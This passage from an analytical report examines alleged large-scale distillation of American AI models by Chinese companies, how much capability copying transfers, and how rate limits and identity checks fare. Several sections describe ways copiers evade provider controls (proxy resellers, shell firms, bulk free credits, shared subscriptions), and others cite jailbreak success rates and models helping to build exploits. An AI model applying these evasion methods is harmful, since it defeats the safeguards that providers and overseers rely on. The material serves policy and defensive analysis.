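Anthropic stands to gain from the accusations. It used the February announcement to argue for chip controls, and it wrote to the senators just before they were due to discuss AI. But the accusations could also hurt it, because each time it reports copying, it shows investors that it can't keep competitors out. On balance, it seems likely that people working for these companies collected Claude's outputs on a large scale through disguised accounts, which is Anthropic's central claim, but the details of who sent how much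 are less certain.

### Testing the government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US government made its most detailed accusation so far. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) is an advisory from the country's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

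The advisory lists the models it says each company copied, so outsiders can check its claims against public release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month.

| Model on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Out before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
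| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, as OpenAI used neither name | Perhaps one |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At most three of the 12 models could have contributed to the original R1. ("GPT-4 Mini" might mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025, and the August models hardly fit that description either.

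Read literally, the advisory implies that GPT-5 helped to train a model that came out seven months before GPT-5 did. The agencies may have meant the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in the middle of 2025 and the new versions of V3 it released later that year, and put the end date too early.

Moonshot's list has other oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Moonshot could have downloaded the model and run it on its own computers without a fake account or a proxy, so using it would be poor evidence for the charge that Chinese companies extract "restricted proprietary functionalities". The list also names one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana, Google's nickname for it.

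The advisory is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report on one important point. The agencies say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up, and its section on Moonshot mentions only Opus by name. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot bought its Fable transcripts from a reseller, since Anthropic might then have seen only the reseller's customers.

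The agencies call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. The figure is not the whole cost of the model, but DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The advisory's most sweeping claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But large campaigns only show how much the companies wanted the outputs, and a developer might collect many answers and gain little from them. The mistakes in the lists look like the result of careless compilation from several sources. They are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of what Anthropic reported, though they don't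 mean the campaigns never happened.

### Chinese papers and insiders

Some of the firmest evidence of copying comes from Chinese researchers who described it themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having GPT-4o mini translate them. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

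Researchers at Alibaba, one of the accused companies, reported in print in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from its American rival OpenAI, to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train models.

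Anyone can read these papers, unlike the providers' private records, but the papers describe a different activity from the alleged campaigns. The teams openly publish their methods and name their teacher models, and 10,750 examples are very few compared with 151 million exchanges. The papers make it more believable that Chinese companies distil American models, but they can't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts or the size of the campaigns.

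The Reuters journalists found that the Chinese government had encouraged distillation in general, including in a manufacturing policy that eight agencies issued in January 2026, but they found no instruction to distil American models. The government has known about the US complaint since at least April, when the White House made it publicly, and US officials raised it with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July.

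People close to the Chinese companies have also spoken anonymously. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on "increasingly effective safeguards against distillation". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

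These reports matter because they don't come from the accusers. If better defences delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI had been relying on distillation to some extent. But the claim that they did comes from one unnamed person, and a developer running late might rather blame American restrictions than its own engineering. Z.AI was also still able to release GLM-5.4 that same week. It was built on an existing model, and Z.AI said that a new design let it match models several times its size.

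### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's September accusations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Z.AI did not immediately comment on the delay to GLM-5.5. Their silence is not an admission, since they may have legal reasons for saying nothing, especially while Washington is considering sanctions. But it means nobody has publicly offered another explanation for the accounts that Anthropic describes.

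When the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation in April, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. At the talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but a US official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

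Insiders disagree more about how much distillation matters than about whether it happens. The US official thought industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Do American companies distil each other?

Elon Musk, who heads the American company xAI, has made the clearest public admission by any AI company's leader of distilling a rival's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, Musk was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI when he told OpenAI's lawyer that AI companies generally do this. The lawyer asked whether that was a yes, and Musk replied, "Partly." According to Mahmood, xAI is also among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation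 attacks.

Musk was under oath and his answer hurt his own position, so it is strong evidence that xAI did some distillation. It is much weaker evidence about other laboratories, because he doesn't run them and had an obvious interest in making xAI's conduct sound normal. Still, according to TechCrunch's report *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, workers in the industry had widely assumed that American laboratories distil one another's models to keep up. Musk did not say how many outputs xAI had collected or whether it had disguised its accounts, so we can't tell from his testimony whether xAI did anything like what Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of.

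## How much ability does a copy gain, and does it keep the safeguards?

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much a model gains from copying by training a student model on a teacher model's outputs and then testing both. The results have changed a good deal as models and methods improved.

### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In March 2023, a Stanford team made imitation look cheap and effective. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand 175 human-written instructions and answers into 52,000, then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

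In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked whether judgements like these were reliable. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data from the web. Paid raters thought about 70% of the best imitator's answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. Tests with right and wrong answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

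The imitators had mostly learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the imitator did 81% of the time. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expertise could easily miss such an error.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions. Training on these raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, which closed almost two thirds of the gap. They concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied dataset, or a better base model. Developers now have both. Alpaca's dataset had about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples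 from 2025, has about 10 billion, according to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models.

### Can a small student approach its teacher?

DeepSeek published much stronger results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. It was distilling its own model, so it had complete reasoning traces and nobody was trying to stop it. It trained six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples from R1. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

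| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32B model scored within about ten points of a teacher some twenty times its size, and it beat the model trained by trial and error. The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse at science and programming. So a student can get very good at one thing without becoming a good general model.

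An outside competitor has a harder job, because it must use whatever a commercial API returns. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a test with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. On the harder MATH set, the score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on questions and answers alone was enough to reach 11%.

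The arithmetic result probably exaggerates what the student learned. The untrained model scored below 1% on school problems, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, and a few worked examples can fix that. On the harder problems, the teachers' reasoning added five points at most.

The value of the reasoning also depends on the task. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a larger model. Removing the reasoning from those answers cut the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not hurt its programming. Code itself shows most of the working, which a final numerical answer leaves out.

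### Can a developer near the frontier save time and money?

The models trained on R1's outputs were far smaller than R1, while companies such as Moonshot already have models close to the best. To measure how much these companies gain from a rival's outputs, somebody would have to train two large models in the same way, one with those outputs and one without. Nobody has published such an experiment, so the best evidence is the judgement of people who train models.

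Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into an area where it has no training process of its own. His example, in his August post, is CritPt, a test of research physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect suitable prompts, get a leading model to answer them, and use the answers for a first round of training. He adds that the model would still need "A TON of work" to perform like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

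Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February gave Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for the corresponding stage of training, so this is enough to improve a model. Training on a rival's answers mostly saves computing. A laboratory with enough chips can generate its own training text, and one with money but too few chips can pay for a rival's answers instead. Lambert doubts, however, that this is a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on the same dispute, also calls frontier outputs a "fantastic" start for reasoning, but doesn't expect Chinese progress to slow massively without them.

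Lambert also thinks the benefit is shrinking. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and most of its cost is in generating the student model's own attempts, which the teacher model's answers can't replace. The teacher can still grade those attempts or supply tasks, so the benefit need not disappear.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models, and a smaller, surprising one often taught better. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student model trained to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in one test, but only 24.4% when its teacher had been allowed to think for longer. The paper suggests that the teacher may then have done more of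 its reasoning internally and put less of it in the text the student learned from. If older or open-weight models teach about as well as the newest ones, a provider that guards only its newest model will not slow its rivals much.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues treated the teacher's ability as a rough upper limit for an imitator. That makes sense if the student copies every answer, including the mistakes, but a distiller can choose which answers to keep. R1 solved 79.8% of the competition problems on a single attempt, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. A student trained only on those majority answers would learn from more accurate answers than the teacher usually gives on a single attempt.

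The student's developer can also combine several teachers or continue with reinforcement learning, a step DeepSeek skipped for its distilled models. Lambert's example of Claude Sonnet overtaking Opus suggests that students sometimes outperform their teachers, though Anthropic had full access to both models. DeepSeek concluded that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A competitor would have to pay for that work itself, and the teacher's provider would probably have released a better model by then.

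### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

In their September advisory, the US agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. DeepSeek's paper contains the best evidence against this, at least for R1. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, using no worked examples and checking its answers with simple rules. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the competition problems, almost as many as R1. DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model but had more conventional training, solved 39.2%. If the paper's account is accurate, most of R1's mathematical ability came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

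DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books at this stage and added no synthetic data, so on its account the answers got in by accident. To rule out copied reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3% on the same test, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary training.

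Sokhansanj argues instead that DeepSeek built strong models even though Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it in February. Lambert thought so few would have a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team. But the figure covers only Claude and only what Anthropic detected, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek separately. It also predates the 12 million exchanges that Anthropic reported for two weeks of July. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those would be 120 to 300 billion tokens, about what he thought could make a difference for the other two companies. The July exchanges can't have helped any model that DeepSeek released before then, so Sokhansanj's argument still has some force for those models.

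Lambert also disputes the advisory's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, given the timing.

The gap between the best US and Chinese models doesn't show how much China gained from copying. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US think tank that wants stronger action against copying, tracks the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, but SCSP concedes that "Convergence does not establish causation." By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9 points. The agencies say the campaigns continued throughout 2025, so on this measure China fell further behind while it was copying, though it might have fallen behind faster without copying.

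Companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.AI most because large technology companies have data from their own products. Overall, the evidence suggests that distillation is a useful shortcut for these companies but doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim.

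### The delay to GLM-5.5

If Chinese developers depend on distillation, better safeguards against it should delay their models. This may have happened with Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Two people told Reuters that the model had missed its planned November release, and one of them partly blamed such safeguards, according to The Business Times. Constantin writes that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work too.

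Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot ask what "partly" means. The safeguards might have delayed Z.AI by a week or by several months. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the person had seen the training schedule or was repeating what colleagues said.

A shortage of chips could have caused the same delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and larger models generally need more computing power to train. On 19 November the US began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power. That was probably too late to explain much of the original delay, but the person who blamed the safeguards said it could push the release into 2027.

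The two causes, safeguards and scarce chips, are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A developer that can no longer get a rival's answers has to generate more training text on its own chips, so the safeguards hurt it most when chips are scarce. Even if the safeguards did slow Z.AI and Moonshot, the delay wouldn't show that they need distillation, especially as Moonshot could turn to other American models.

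### Do copies lose the teacher's safeguards?

Wildeford and Bearman warn that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards, which makes the copy easier to misuse. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. Others are separate programs that check requests and answers on the provider's computers. A distiller receives only outputs, so it can't copy those programs, but it can copy the refusals if they are in the data used to train the copy.

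Gudibande and colleagues found that as they trained student models on more ChatGPT data, the students produced less toxic text and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. That data came from ordinary conversations, some of which would have included refusals. A competitor that asks only for code and mathematics, and discards refusals as failed answers, would not teach its student to refuse anything. The experiment also used small models and measured offensive language, which is very different from help with a cyberattack.

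In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without its separate filtering system gave unsafe answers to 25% of requests, and to 86% when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With the filter on, the figure under jailbreaks fell to 4%. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without that filter. Publishing the weights causes this problem, so it would exist even if DeepSeek had never seen an American model's output.

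Government testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published five reports on these models since January 2025. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, calls their safeguards "consistently weak" and reports that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to assist with hacking or online fraud. When CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3 together, the model helped to develop software exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is less critical and calls that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

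These tests show that a finished model has weak safeguards, but not why. The developer may have lost them through distillation or never put much effort into them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had published safety results for the specific model, and only nine of those had them by the day of release. The companies include Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which neither Anthropic's September report nor the agencies' advisory accuses of copying. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, so the count is weak evidence about the safeguards themselves.

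Z.AI is a partial exception. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A researcher quoted there, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in China. Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. So a developer accused of distillation can still add its own safeguards, but people who run the published weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

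A teacher's refusals might also limit what a student learns to do. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the exploit test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller few examples, so this would fit the 2023 finding that students improve mainly on what their training data covers. But GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber than overall. CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, while its overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

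Sokhansanj has asked CAISI to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. One way would be to train two copies of the same student model on the same teacher model's answers, keeping the refusals for one copy and removing them for the other, and then compare both with the student before training. If the student's safeguards were already almost as weak before training, stopping distillation might make Chinese models less capable, but it would not make them more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

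## Can rate limits, identity checks and regional bans keep competitors out?

A provider can try to keep competitors out by controlling who may open an account and how much each account may use. Rate limits cap the requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. Identity and payment checks require customers to show who they are, and regional bans exclude people in certain countries and sometimes the companies they own abroad. Providers can also vet applicants to student, research and start-up programmes more closely, or charge enough to make bulk copying expensive.

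### Who may open an account

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* says Anthropic blocks users in China more rigorously than any other provider. A new customer needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported regions. Before that, a Chinese company could get access through a foreign subsidiary.

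The ownership rule works best against companies that are open about who owns them, and much less well against a shell company of the kind Anthropic says MiniMax set up. Regional bans also do not keep out domestic competitors, such as xAI.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity. According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, these users need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks. Anthropic may ask for verification when users try to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine account check.

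Most customers never have to show ID. Anthropic added ID checks to its privacy policy with effect from 8 July. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's explanation that the checks were for a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Qian, who studies the Chinese market for American models, could still use Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering a check.

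OpenAI's models are easier to reach. Chinese users can generally open and keep a ChatGPT account with a virtual private network (which hides their location), a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to the WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

### What cap would have stopped the Alibaba campaign?

In its June letter, Anthropic called the campaign it attributed to Alibaba the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which is 45 days, and used almost 25,000 accounts, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports. The average use per account was

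$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000 \text{ exchanges}}{25{,}000 \text{ accounts}} = 1{,}152 \text{ exchanges}$$

or about 26 a day. A programmer who asked Claude a question every 20 minutes through an eight-hour day would send almost as many.

| Daily cap per account | Most that 25,000 accounts could collect in 45 days | Accounts needed to collect 28.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112.5 million | 6,400 |
| 26 | 29.3 million | 24,600 |
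| 10 | 11.3 million | 64,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 million | 640,000 |

A cap of 10 requests a day per account would have reduced the campaign by about 60%, unless its operators had opened another 39,000 accounts. It would also have cut off many paying customers by mid-morning. Programmers would suffer most, because a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands) can send a new request after every command and might use up its allowance on one bug. A business that sends all its customers' questions through a single account may need thousands of requests a day.

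Limiting each account to one request a day would make Claude almost worthless to customers, yet the 25,000 accounts could still have collected 1.1 million answers. According to Lambert, distillation datasets usually contain around a million prompts.

Daily use per open account may have been higher than the average. Anthropic closes suspicious accounts and the operators replace them, so many of the 25,000 probably didn't last the full 45 days. If they lasted a week on average, each made about 165 exchanges a day while it was open. A cap of 100 a day would then have had some effect, but it would still have restricted many programmers.

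Other campaigns made fewer requests per account. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. That is an average of two prompts per user per day, far below any cap a provider could sensibly set. OpenAI then banned the accounts and tightened its sign-up controls.

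Rate limits still help, because without them a single account could have run the whole Alibaba campaign at about seven requests a second. With them, a copier needs thousands of accounts, and the provider can compare their sign-up and payment details. The provider can also give new accounts a low cap and raise it as they build up a payment history, which slows anyone who has to keep replacing accounts. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage.

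### Would the price put a competitor off?

The cost of the Alibaba campaign depends on how many tokens each exchange contained, which Anthropic hasn't published. Lambert estimated 10,000 to 25,000 for the February campaigns. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests a figure closer to 1,000, but it is too vague to rely on. The table prices every token at $20 per million, the October 2026 price of output from Claude Opus 5.5. This probably overstates the list-price bill, because providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. The last column applies the 70 to 90% discount from the official price that Qian found among Chinese resellers.

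| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at list price | Cost through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 billion | $0.6 million | $0.06 to 0.17 million |
| 10,000 | 288 billion | $5.8 million | $0.6 to 1.7 million |
| 25,000 | 720 billion | $14.4 million | $1.4 to 4.3 million |

At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total cost at list price is about what DeepSeek said it spent on the final training run of V3. That cost could stop a university team, but probably not a company the size of Alibaba. The bill for each account would be about $230 over the 45 days, which wouldn't look unusual for a programmer.

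Raising prices would hurt the provider more than the copier. At ten times the list price, the campaign would cost $58 million, about 0.3% of the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly spent on research computing. Ordinary customers would face the same increase, and many could switch to cheaper open-weight models. Charging only the heaviest users more would not solve this, because each account in the campaign used the model fairly lightly.

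Discounts and free trials make copying even cheaper. Qian reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API customers. The credit from 25,000 accounts would total $125,000, enough for 6.25 billion output tokens at the Opus price. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If a provider doesn't check new accounts carefully, its free credit could therefore cover the cost of copying its model.

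The same problem affects programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups. In February Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these programmes most often and that it had strengthened its checks on them. Qian also lists educational and corporate discounts among the resellers' sources of cheap access.

### How access leaks

A proxy reseller, known in Chinese as a "transfer station", runs a server outside China that forwards a customer's request to the provider as its own and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through a Chinese payment app. Qian describes a trade in which some businesses supply accounts, others run the servers and others find customers. If a provider shuts one reseller down, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

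Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misunderstand this market when they describe proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for copying. Professors, students, hobbyists and software developers also use them, because they want a better model than they can get at home. On this account, the regional ban helps distillers in one way, because it sends many innocent users to the same resellers, and their requests make the distillers' requests harder to detect.

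If Anthropic lifted its regional ban, users who now go through resellers could buy from it directly, and the remaining reseller traffic would look more suspicious. But Chinese laboratories could also sign up, either openly or through a subsidiary. Anthropic would then have to find and refuse its competitors one by one, which is harder than refusing a whole country.

Providers also sell their models through cloud companies, and aggregators offer many providers' models through a single API. A distiller can divide its requests among all of these, so no company sees the whole campaign. According to the agencies, some aggregators automatically obscure details that would identify a user, and distillers' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. If a customer also sends requests through a cloud company under another name, Anthropic can't count them toward a cap on its own API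 unless the two companies compare records.

Subscriptions are another weak point. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which saves money because a flat monthly fee buys far more tokens than the same amount spent on the API. Qian describes resellers dividing one $200 plan among several customers, who look to the provider like a single heavy user.

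A competitor can also buy other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. If a software company in a permitted country pays for Claude, keeps its records and later sells them, the buyer never opens an account, so the provider cannot identify, limit or ban it. Martindale calls this an "elusive vector", in contrast to direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. Proxy resellers could easily supply such records, because every request and answer passes through their servers. Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit this way, but Qian could not verify that resellers systematically sell their customers' conversations. Datasets of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 do circulate on the website Hugging Face with no clear source.

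Buying from resellers carries a risk for the distiller too. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, audited 17 proxies and found that many had secretly substituted other models. One model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real one scored 84%. A laboratory that trained on such answers would be copying a weaker model than it had paid for. It can test the answers before using them, but that takes time, and discarding the bad ones cancels some of the resellers' discount.

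### What honest users pay

Identity checks collect sensitive data from innocent people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that Anthropic's checks can collect a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements of the user's face, and that the plan raised concerns about biometric data. SC Media notes that users had already criticised Persona for how long it keeps data and for its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who also has a stake in Anthropic.

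Anthropic says it collects only what it needs, doesn't train models on the data and leaves the images on Persona's systems. However, it lets Persona use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. A user who doesn't want a third party to hold a scan of their face has no other way to pass the check.

Stricter vetting for special programmes burdens people with little money or few formal credentials, some of whom help the provider. In August, outside researchers told OpenAI about a vulnerability similar to the one distillers had exploited in July. A provider that makes work harder for independent security researchers may get fewer such reports.

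The checks can also harm people who have never used the model. Qian writes that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for someone else. Criminals can later reuse those people's faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the people recruited are left with the legal trouble. Each new check increases the demand for borrowed identities, though Anthropic doesn't cause the fraud.

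### What the controls achieve

Access controls make it harder to copy a model quietly. A company that trains on answers from one account in its own name can say it misread the contract, but that excuse is hardly plausible if it used thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban. Whatever a court would make of it, the provider then has evidence of deliberate evasion that it would not have if anyone could use the model anonymously and without limit.

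The controls also slow copiers down and raise their costs, though it's hard to measure by how much. OpenAI says it aims to let copiers get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. It sometimes bans tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. So many bans show that OpenAI is catching people, but also that accounts are still easy to open.

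Anthropic gave a more useful measure in October, when it said that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Account controls are only one of its defences, so the reduction can't all be attributed to them. The width of the range also matters, because a 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 2.9 million exchanges, well above the million or so that Lambert considers typical, while a 99% cut would leave 288,000.

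The controls are more effective together than separately. Suppose a copier wants E exchanges, each account makes c exchanges a day and lasts L days before the provider closes it, and a new account costs k dollars to set up. Then

$$\text{cost of accounts} = \frac{E}{c \times L} \times k$$

A rate limit lowers c, and an identity check raises k. Qian reports that iris scans for Worldcoin, an identity-verification project, sold on the black market for under $30, which gives a rough guide to k. At $30 each, the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign would have cost $750,000, or less than three cents per exchange.

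If Anthropic had closed each account after three days instead of 45, the operators would have needed 375,000 accounts, which would have cost $11.25 million. To impose the same cost with a rate limit alone, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer to fewer than two exchanges a day. Closing accounts quickly doesn't affect honest customers, as long as the provider doesn't mistake them for distillers.

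## Can monitoring tell a competitor from an ordinary customer?

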